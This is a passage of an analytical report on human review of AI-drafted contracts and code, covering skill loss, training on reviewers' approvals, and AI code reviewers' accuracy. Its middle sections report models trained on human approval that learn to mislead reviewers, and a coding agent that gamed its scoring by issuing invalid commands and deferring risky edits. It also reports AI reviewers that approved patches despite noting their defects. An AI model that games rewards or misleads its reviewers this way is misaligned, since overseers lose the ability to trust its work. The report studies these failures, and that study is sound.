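In colonoscopy, the AI looks for problems and the doctor decides what to do about them. The closest legal parallel is a lawyer who gets used to software that flags risky clauses and then has to review a contract without it. AI drafting takes away a different part of the work, and more of it. The doctors still steered the camera and looked at every part of the bowel, while a lawyer who only reviews drafts no longer writes at all, so her skills might fade further than theirs. But she can reread a clause as often as she likes, while a doctor may see an adenoma for only a second or two.

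The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* discusses when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose her feel for a strategic omission, but the example is hypothetical and includes no measurements. To find out, researchers would have to test the same lawyers without AI, before and after the two years, on contracts with planted omissions. Worledge and colleagues' experiment with law students and the experiments with programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Khojah and colleagues did not include such a test, because each looked at performance over a short time.

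In a survey of developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that with AI they searched and read documentation less, talked problems through with colleagues less, and less often used a debugger to run code line by line and see what it does. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported little or no change in how much they wrote original code, fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own. If these reports are accurate, developers still practise much of what checking requires, but they do less of the reading and tracing that teaches people how unfamiliar code behaves.

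### Where the next reviewers will come from

*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) argues that computer science students get fewer and fewer chances to develop their understanding of software by writing it. Programmers used to continue learning at work by having senior colleagues correct their code, but most of the reviewers Newman and colleagues surveyed said that reviewing now felt less like mentoring.

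Law firms have relied on a similar arrangement, in which a junior lawyer writes the first draft, a senior lawyer corrects it heavily, and a client pays for at least some of the junior's hours. If an AI system can produce that draft in ten minutes, clients won't want to pay for a junior to spend a day on it. The firm can still have her write one for practice, but it must then pay for her time itself, and she may leave for a competitor once she is trained.

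The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 20 senior reviewers, one of whom retires each year, and needs eight years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring juniors from 2027 to 2030, it saves money at once and still has 20 reviewers until 2035. Then it goes four years without a replacement and drops to 16. It could hire trained people from other firms, but only if those firms had kept training them.

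Employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers. Economists disagree about why, so it isn't clear how much AI has reduced junior hiring. Employers may be giving juniors' tasks to AI systems. But higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom also hurt software companies badly, and juniors are often the first to suffer when a company stops recruiting. Hiring would recover after an ordinary downturn, but it might not if AI has taken over the tasks. The cause matters less for the supply of reviewers, because juniors who aren't hired miss the training in either case.

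Researchers also disagree about whether AI makes junior programmers more useful to employers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 187,489 developers in which the less able gained more from GitHub's Copilot. It also reports that when Italy blocked ChatGPT, less experienced programmers there worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The ban involved an early version of ChatGPT, and juniors may do better with current tools. If they do, some companies may want more junior programmers.

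### Why the loss may not matter much

Professions have given up skills before without collapsing. Few programmers today can write machine instructions, because programs called compilers have translated their code into them for decades. Lawyers were copying clauses from templates long before AI, so many have never written a liability clause from scratch. Both groups used the time they saved to work on harder problems, and experts may do the same when AI drafts for them.

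Mitchell and colleagues reply to a version of this argument that an older tool such as a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. This is convincing for an agent that is deleting files or sending payments, but less so for a draft contract, which a lawyer can read before anyone acts on it. A better reply is that AI is less reliable than a compiler. Programmers can safely forget machine code because compilers make so few mistakes that nobody has to check their output. People still have to check AI drafts, and they need drafting skills to do it.

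A stronger argument is that checking depends on only part of what drafters know. To find the missing data-leak exception, a lawyer has to ask what could go wrong, but she doesn't have to be good at wording the clause. If she writes detailed instructions for the AI system, or keeps the company's playbook up to date, she asks that question all the time. Newman and colleagues' respondents said that their reviews had shifted towards design and intent. But the developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* felt they had less control over design when they used AI. And a lawyer who also lets the AI system write the instructions gets no practice in asking what could go wrong.

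Reviewing is also a form of practice. Someone who reads 300 contracts a year sees more clauses than someone who writes 30, and may learn a lot from them if she finds out what she missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed far more silent defects after seeing their first results, but contract reviewers rarely get such feedback.

AI can also teach. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported Shen's work, the participants who learned most used the assistant to build their understanding as well as to produce code. A junior lawyer can ask an AI system at any hour why a liability cap usually has exceptions, and she may get a better answer than she would from a tired partner. But she has to want the explanation, even though her employer asked only for the contract.

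Finally, most of the evidence covers an hour or a few months, and people may adapt over time. Mitchell and colleagues answer that AI systems are changing too fast for people to adapt. Short studies can overstate the loss of skill by recording a temporary dip, or understate it by ending before a slow decline becomes visible.

### Ways to keep in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for the same reason, and the World Economic Forum compares such work to pilots flying without autopilot. A law department could have each reviewer draft one contract in twenty herself, preferably an unusual one, and have a colleague correct it.

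They also propose rotation, which includes moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish centres did something similar by accident. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. The study has too many confounders to show that rotation fails, but it is a reason not to assume that unaided work is enough. The doctors weren't doing those examinations as training, and nobody told them what they had missed.

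Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI system's. Before opening the payroll draft, the lawyer would spend five minutes listing what could go wrong: the supplier might lose the employees' bank details, pay them late or go bankrupt. Then she would look for the clause that deals with each problem. A programmer could write down that the shares of a restaurant bill must add up to the total, and try splitting £10 between three people before reading the code. This seems the most promising of the remedies, because the list helps reviewers notice some omissions and writing it exercises the drafting skills that checking needs. But it is easy to skip on a busy day, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

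Planting faults in AI drafts could give reviewers the feedback they lack. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students given deliberately faulty AI code reported that they had practised reading, tracing and repairing it. Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Loss of trust is less of a worry with AI drafts, which reviewers often trust too much, but somebody has to remove every planted fault before the draft goes out.

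Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through comprehension audits at AI laboratories. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. A team could pass if different people understood different parts. An audit would reveal if nobody understood the work, but the staff would still need practice or training to fix that.

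Mitchell and colleagues list their remedies and call on other researchers to evaluate them. A large law firm or software company could run its own evaluation. It could randomly assign half its reviewers to draft something without AI every fortnight, then after a year have all of them check the same unfamiliar drafts with planted omissions. If it had also tested everyone at the start, it would learn whether the practice helped and how much of their ability to check the other reviewers had lost without it.

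## What do AI systems learn from their reviewers' corrections?

When a lawyer adds the missing data-leak exception to the payroll contract, she fixes only that contract. If the company behind the AI system trains it on her correction, the system's later drafts may include the exception. But the company would then probably train it on her approvals too, including those of drafts with faults she missed.

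### How a review becomes training data

The quickest kind of review is a single keystroke. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, predicts a programmer's next edit as she types, and she presses Tab to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains its model on those keystrokes. In their simplified version, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if she doesn't, while showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing a suggestion is

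$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training pushes the model to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

A missing keystroke is harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this method, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. The programmer may have disliked the suggestion or may just have been interrupted, for example by a phone call.

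Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on how people respond to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the company can turn users' responses into scores and release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

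Other methods require more work from the expert, such as pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. AI developers also pay lawyers and engineers to grade drafts, or to write scoring guides that an AI grader applies to drafts the experts never see. A guide for the payroll contract might give two points for a limit on liability and three for a data-leak exception. Such a guide is much more informative than an approval, but like a playbook, it covers only what its author thought of.

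### Whose reviews the companies may use

For the main coding products, whether a review can become training data depends mostly on the type of account. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to train on individual users' interactions with its assistant, Copilot, from 24 April 2026. The data can include suggestions the user accepted or changed, and her ratings. GitHub doesn't train on stored private code, but it may train on prompts and snippets from a session on that code.

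Anthropic's *Data usage* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* make similar distinctions. The last entry in the table comes from *Cursor*, a possibly outdated guide from Defra, the British environment department.

| Product | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | May train on sessions unless the user opts out | No training on sessions |
| Claude Code | Trains on sessions if the user leaves the setting on | No training unless the customer chooses to share |
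| Cursor | May train on sessions if the user turns Privacy Mode off | Privacy Mode on by default |

These terms could easily exclude corrections from the best reviewers. Engineers who maintain a bank's payment system probably use business accounts, so their corrections aren't used for training, while a student's are used unless she opts out. AI companies can get data from professionals in other ways. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and Anthropic runs a programme through which organisations can volunteer their Claude Code sessions.

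Lawyers need to be careful about which account they use because they owe their clients confidentiality. They may also need to protect privilege, the rule that lets a client keep communications with a lawyer from the other side in a dispute. If a lawyer pastes the payroll contract into a personal Claude account with the training setting on, Anthropic's terms let the company train on the contract, even if it is confidential. If she uses her firm's business account, Anthropic does not train on the contract by default. But Anthropic has separate terms for material that business users report through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so she should read them before rating a confidential draft.

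Employers can also set stricter rules than the vendors do. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval. A law firm that doesn't share its corrections with the vendor can still learn from them by adding the data-leak exception to its playbook or to a private drafting tool.

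### From approvals to a better-scoring draft

Developers can rarely get people to judge every draft a model produces during training, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would approve.

They start with a collection of instructions, drafts and verdicts. For each instruction *x* and draft *y*, the reward model produces a score *r*, which a standard formula converts into a predicted chance of approval:

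$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(x,y)}}.$$

A score of 0 means a 50% chance and a score of 2 means about 88%. The developers then compare the predictions with the real verdicts. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the reviewer actually did. If the model gave a draft an 88% chance and the reviewer approved it, the penalty is 0.13, but if she rejected it, the penalty is 2.13. An algorithm adjusts the reward model, a little at a time, to make the total penalty as small as possible. (Many developers instead ask people which of two drafts is better, and apply the same formula to the difference between the two scores.)

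Developers can now train the drafter without a human reviewer. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the drafter writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the drafter to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original drafter. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that without this penalty, the drafter may end up producing nonsense that still scores highly.

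None of these steps measures whether a draft is correct. If lawyers approve 80 of every 100 contracts that lack a data-leak exception, the best prediction for such a contract is an 80% chance of approval, however much it later costs the client. The reward model may also learn to reward features that have little to do with quality. *AutoRule* (2025) cites research in which training a model only to write longer answers worked about as well as training it with a reward model. The exceptions for fraud and injury in the motor supply agreement could similarly raise its score, because they make a limit on liability look complete.

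Reviewers can also reject drafts that are right. *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that human feedback may limit a model that is more capable than the people grading it. A lawyer who strikes out an unfamiliar but better clause teaches the AI to use the familiar one.

### Why approval can favour the worse system

In a hypothetical example, two AI systems each draft 1,000 contracts, and reviewers approve every draft in which they see no error. System B makes an error in 10% of its drafts, but its errors are subtle and reviewers see only a fifth of them. System C makes an error in 5% of its drafts, and reviewers see all of its errors.

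| | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 100 | 50 |
| Faulty drafts that reviewers reject | 20 | 50 |
| Drafts that reviewers approve | 980 | 950 |
| Correct drafts | 900 | 950 |
| Faulty drafts that go into use | 80 | 0 |

A developer who chooses by approval rate picks B (98%) over C (95%), although C is right more often. The choice looks even worse in the last row, where 80 of B's errors reach clients while all of C's go back for repair.

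If *e* is the share of drafts that are faulty and *d* is the detection rate, then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - e \times d.$$

Training on approval therefore reduces the errors that reviewers catch. A drafter can do this by making fewer errors, which lowers *e*, or by making errors that are harder to see, which lowers *d*, and the approval rate is the same either way.

Approval rates rank the two systems correctly once reviewers catch more than half of B's errors, because B's approval rate then drops below 95%. They also do so if reviewers catch the same share of both systems' errors, even if that share is low. The danger therefore arises when one system's errors are easier to spot than the other's. Dissanayake and colleagues found large differences in visibility among the six faults they planted.

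In practice, developers adjust one drafter instead of choosing between two finished systems, but the same thing can happen. If reviewers approve all sound contracts, which include the data-leak exception, and four-fifths of those that omit it, training favours adding the exception, but only by a small margin. If the exception makes the clause look odd, and more than a fifth of reviewers reject it for that reason, the drafter scores better by leaving it out. A drafter that inserts a query about whether data leaks should be exempt may score even lower, because a busy reviewer will send the contract back as unfinished.

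### Did training make models more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For the programming part, they trained a small model to solve coding puzzles. Each puzzle came with 34 tests on average, but to imitate human approval, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest. They based this on a pilot study in which reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

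After the training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. The students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the change. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it improved at the task and misled people far less often.

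In the other part of the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after the model was trained with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

These question-answering results now look unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models had never seen the texts. The model in training saw only the opening of each text, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was too little to answer the question. Training could therefore teach it to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When they reran one of the two question-answering setups with a newer model and the full texts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

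Wen's team told the critics that the reward models' limited view was intentional, since some human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. This defence is weak because those judges had other help. Still, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming part. They did find that training had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

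So the study is poor evidence of how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people. But some reviewers are in the same position as that reward model. A lawyer who approves the payroll contract without opening the master agreement behind it can judge only whether the contract sounds right. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, as distinct from paid graders. A programmer who accepts an edit at work is giving user feedback.

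Training recently went wrong in two ways for Composer, a working product. Cursor used to discard cases in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Both behaviors exploited the scoring rules rather than the reviewers' blind spots, so they don't confirm Wen's result, but they do show how readily training produces behavior that scores well without meeting the goal.

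Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish and notice when the agent hasn't helped. This is convincing for faults that get in the user's way. But a programmer whose invoice function works for every honest customer has no reason to complain that it doesn't check who owns the invoice.

### Tired reviewers as teachers

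Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking AI agents makes people worse at checking, and that training agents on reviewers' approvals can make this worse. An alert reviewer studies an agent's plan and may withhold approval, while a tired one accepts it because it reads well. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then check the next plans less carefully, and those approvals feed back into training.

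A developer who judges a system by its approval rate might not notice that reviewers are catching fewer errors. Suppose 10% of the system's drafts contain errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of the faulty drafts approve 94% of all drafts. If overwork then reduces their detection rate to 40%, they approve 96%. The system appears to have improved, although the quality of its drafts hasn't changed.

At the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers silently approved far more pull requests than they commented on. A developer who trained an AI system on those silent approvals could not tell whether a reviewer had read the code carefully or just clicked approve.

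Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential, and no study has yet traced the whole loop. It also requires the AI company to train on everyday approvals, which the terms for most business accounts rule out by default. Paid graders who work at a reasonable pace wouldn't weaken the signal in the same way. The loop seems most likely where a developer retrains often on individual users' reactions, and Mitchell and colleagues' remedy makes sense there. They would allow training on approvals only if someone regularly checks them against an independent measure of oversight quality. Planted faults could provide that measure.

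### What corrections do fix

Corrections are better training material than approvals because they contain the answer. If thousands of lawyers add a data-leak exception to payroll contracts, an AI system trained on their edits will start to include it, which will help the lawyers who used to miss it. The system can learn to avoid the backwards comparison in the invoice function even more easily, since nearly every programmer who runs the code will correct it.

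The published gains from this kind of training are real, but most of them are gains in user approval. Cursor reports a higher acceptance rate and fewer complaints, and GitHub reports that training on Microsoft employees' data raised acceptance in several programming languages. The share of edits that stay in the code is a somewhat better measure, because programmers tend to remove edits that cause trouble, but it still counts edits with defects that nobody has noticed.

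As common errors disappear, a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones that reviewers seldom notice and so seldom correct. To remove these, developers need information that doesn't depend on what a reviewer saw, such as a failed test or an incident report for code. They don't need it for every draft. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of an AI evaluator, and after long training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Adding known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Those problems had definite answers, so a model that drafts contracts might need independent information on a larger share of its drafts.

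### Why the truth arrives later for contracts

Feedback on code comes quickly because people can run it right away. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to get slower as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

If the payroll supplier leaks the employees' bank details three years after signature, the lesson about clause 12 comes three years late. A developer releasing a new version every five hours would have released more than 5,000 by then. The law and the way the company drafts may also have changed.

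Disputes are also rare and hard to learn from. If one contract in a hundred leads to a dispute, 1,000 contracts produce ten disputes, and the parties may settle most of those in private. Someone then has to work out which clause caused the loss, or whether the client would have lost anyway. Whether a clause counts as a failure also depends on the client. The missing exception in the motor supply agreement hurts the buyer but helps the supplier, so a developer that trained the AI drafter on both sides' results without recording which side each client was on would teach it nothing useful.

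A faster substitute is to have several experts re-examine a sample of approved contracts with no time limit. Wen and colleagues describe such judgements as the usual way to establish what is correct, but too expensive for large-scale training. Using them to compare systems is more affordable. A panel that rechecked 400 drafts from each system in the earlier example should find about 40 faulty ones from B and 20 from C, and chance would rarely reverse that order. The panel would still have to catch B's subtle errors, so its members need more time than the original reviewers had, and probably a list of planted omissions to check how many they catch.

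### Should an expert teach the system that may replace her?

The people who see what others miss make the most useful corrections, but they also have the most to lose by sharing what they see. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this the codifier's curse. In its model, the stock of knowledge available for automation grows through deliberate research and expert checking. The contribution from checking is the time experts spend on it multiplied by the share of their work that software records. When a lawyer resolves an unusual case in a system that records her solution, similar cases become less unusual and her employer needs her less.

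Catalini and colleagues expect experts to share what they know, even though experts as a group would gain by withholding it. Few experts know anything unique, so if one refuses to write a scoring guide, another will write it for pay. The economists compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off.

An example with invented numbers shows how even a small chance that others will accept an offer can give each lawyer a reason to accept it. A developer offers each of 101 lawyers £20,000 for a scoring guide, and a single guide is enough to automate work worth £50,000 to each of them. If they all refuse, they all keep the work. But if each of the other 100 has just a 1% chance of accepting, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A lawyer who refuses then gives up £20,000 for a 37% chance of keeping £50,000, which is worth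 about £18,300 on average. She does slightly better by accepting, as does any other lawyer who makes the same calculation.

She has even less choice about ordinary corrections. If the payroll contract lacks a data-leak exception, she has to add it to protect her client, and the software can record the change. She can withhold only her explanation, which would make the correction less useful for training, but also for a junior colleague who wants to learn why the exception matters. She also benefits from teaching the system, because she no longer has to fix the same clause every week.

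The theory may also overstate how fast an expert's knowledge loses its value, because new laws and new kinds of deal keep producing problems that nobody has recorded. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect pay to shift towards people who can verify AI output and accept responsibility for it. That would reward good reviewers for some time, even while their corrections help to automate the work.

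Nobody appears to have measured whether experts withhold the reasons for their corrections, and it would be hard to tell from their review records. A reviewer who keeps her reasons to herself to protect her job leaves the same approvals and edits without comments as one who had no time to explain. A law firm that wants the reasons could pay for them, for instance by counting each new playbook rule towards the reviewer's billing target. It could also keep the rules out of the vendor's training data, so that her knowledge helps her own firm before it helps competitors.

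## Can a second AI system do the checking?

An employer who can't find enough good reviewers can have another AI system read the drafts. By April 2026, AI reviewers were reading 84% of pull requests at the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied. Several software projects require a person to read AI-written code before it is merged, while one company forbids its staff to review code.

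### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring a person to approve every change. He reports no new experiment and reasons from published evidence of what coding agents can do.

Monperrus claims that agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can read the full file, the tests and the history of every changed function, then fix a defect and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone. It can also explain each change in writing, which he thinks spreads knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's comments. He concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation and need mentoring or pair programming to replace it.

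Monperrus calls the usual arrangement, in which AI writes and a person approves, a dead end. Reviewers looking at hundreds of plausible lines can't see the subtle errors in them, so they approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as AI drafts faster. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus expects that time to become less and less useful as AI reviewers find more of the faults.

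In his scheme, an independent agent reviews each change and calls in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a stated risk threshold. He would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Ordinary features, bug fixes and updates would need only the agent's approval.

His criticism of human review fits the growth in silent approvals and Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects. But it doesn't follow that an AI reviewer would do better, and much of his evidence concerns writing code, not reviewing it. He points out that by late 2025 the best agents resolved over 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. A task counts as resolved if the agent's proposed change, or patch, passes the benchmark's tests. *How Much Effort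 Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that stricter tests reject 18.6% of the patches that passed.

The exceptions also depend on someone recognising a high-risk change before anyone has read it. The function that lets customers download invoices would probably count as an ordinary feature, yet it gave every customer access to everyone else's bills. A team could have a person review all changes to billing code, but it would have to think of such a rule for each part of its software.

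### Rules for and against human review

Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, voted on AI-written contributions in August 2026. The ballot had nine options, from a full ban to conditional permission, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*. The winning option, Choice 5 in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it, and they are responsible for its quality.

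This is a weaker safeguard than a second reader, because the person who must review the code is also the person who submits it, and often told the AI system what to write. The resolution encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that a maintainer therefore can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the change.

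Other projects have similar rules. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool for building websites, requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code or text before asking anyone else to. After nuisance contributions rose during 2025, the compiler project LLVM adopted *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, which requires a human author to vouch that each contribution is worth the time it takes to review. These rules protect volunteers from reading code that its own author hasn't read. They may also catch some faults, but neither project gives a detection rate.

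*付録 C* is a translated appendix to the AI security standard published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation. It tells teams to check that AI-generated code comes with a record of its origin, including human involvement, and to reject code with incomplete records before merging it. A record of human involvement is useful after an accident, but a team can fill one in without anybody having read the code closely.

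The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, leaves the checking of code to AI. The company's technology chief, McCarthy (2026), lists the team's two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The developer Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, says that nobody on the team even looks at the code. People write specifications and scenarios (stories of what a user should be able to do), and AI models judge how well the running software satisfies them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this inverts the way we assign responsibility for software. McCarthy calls the experiment a success but gives no count of the faults that reached customers, so outsiders can't compare it with ordinary review.

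### Ninety patches that passed their tests

Shen and colleagues measured how well AI reviewers catch code that looks right but is wrong. They used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed SWE-bench's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of every label showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small, cheap Haiku 5.5, reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Each reviewer had the original bug report and the whole codebase, and could run the code and write its own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix. Its instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

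| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
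| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Even at the best setting, the AI reviewer approved 45% of the wrong patches. Extra effort clearly helped Opus and Haiku, though the benefit for Sonnet was less certain. Nearly all of Opus's gain came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus sometimes gave its verdict without any reasoning, and it approved the patch every time it did so.

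A reviewer like this modestly improves the quality of accepted code. Suppose 167 of 1,000 patches are wrong, about the rate Shen and colleagues found among Django patches that pass the benchmark. Opus at medium effort would accept about 79 of the wrong patches and reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones. Its review would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 90.9%.

The 45% probably overstates how much the models overlooked, because the stricter tests are based on the official fix and may check for behaviour the bug report never mentioned. If nobody had told the programmer of the bill splitter what to do with a leftover penny, a test that accepted only one answer would be unfair. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether the bug report required the tested behaviour for each wrong patch. It found that the report clearly did in only 6 of the 55 cases and didn't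 in 32. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of the six. But the judge was also Opus 5.5, which may be inclined to excuse what Opus 5.5 missed, and six patches are too few to give a detection rate.

Across all nine settings, the reviewers raised 27 false alarms by rejecting patches counted as correct, but in 18 of those cases they had found a real defect that the official fix shares.

Opus at medium effort rejected 53% of the wrong patches, and Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers recognised 45% of silent defects, but the tasks were too different to show which is the better checker. The programmers checked short functions against a page of explicit requirements, while the models checked changes to a large codebase against a bug report. Two of the three researchers who tested the models work at Trust My Bot, whose coding tool has an AI review every change, yet they conclude that no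 setting is a strong gate against wrong patches.

### Defects described and then approved

The AI reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews (38%), the written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it described part of it. In these cases, the model classed the defect as unimportant or as not covered by the bug report.

A company that merges every patch the AI reviewer passes ignores the warnings in the feedback. A programmer who reads the feedback can overrule the verdict, and she may know that the customer cares about a case the model dismissed. If people had acted on all 111 warnings, the share of reviews that stopped a wrong patch would have risen from 41% to 64% across the nine settings. But they would also have had to read the feedback on correct patches, and Shen and colleagues didn't count the needless warnings in it.

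### A reviewer designed to hold back

OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on every pull request in its own repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to comments are positive. It also reports that fewer merged changes now need a follow-up bug fix, but gives no number. These findings come from OpenAI, which sells the tool, and they don't show how many faults the reviewer misses.

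OpenAI accepted more misses on purpose. Developers stop using a reviewer that cries wolf, so the company wanted it to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *B* the cost of the bug, *V* the cost of checking the comment and *F* the damage done by a false alarm, the reviewer should comment when

$$pB > V + (1-p)F.$$

Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another 5 minutes. The condition becomes 60*p* > 10 + 5(1 − *p*), which holds only when *p* is above about 23%. A reviewer with a 20% suspicion should therefore not report it. But if the bug would leak customers' bills and take 100 hours to clean up, even a 1% suspicion is worth reporting. So the reviewer needs to know how much harm a fault could do, which depends on who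 uses the software and for what.

A clean report from an AI reviewer means that it found no problem that met its threshold for reporting. Trębacz (2025), in a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said OpenAI was already seeing people treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe to release.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose a person misses 40% of faults and an AI reviewer misses 30%. If both check the same 100 drafts, each with one fault, the AI misses 30. If the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, she catches 60% of those 30, and 12 get through. But if she misses every fault the AI misses, all 30 get through and her check adds nothing. Each reviewer's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a company can't tell from published miss rates how much a second reviewer helps.

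Shen and colleagues' results show that two models can miss many of the same errors. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses were independent, about 13 patches should have got past both models, but 21 did. Using both would therefore have raised the number caught from Opus's 29 to 34, compared with about 42 if their misses were independent.

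Some of that overlap may be sound judgement, since both models may have accepted patches that broke no stated requirement. The two models also come from the same company and probably share much of their training. Two models from different companies might overlap less, and so might a person and a model. Running the same model again is unlikely to help much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict.

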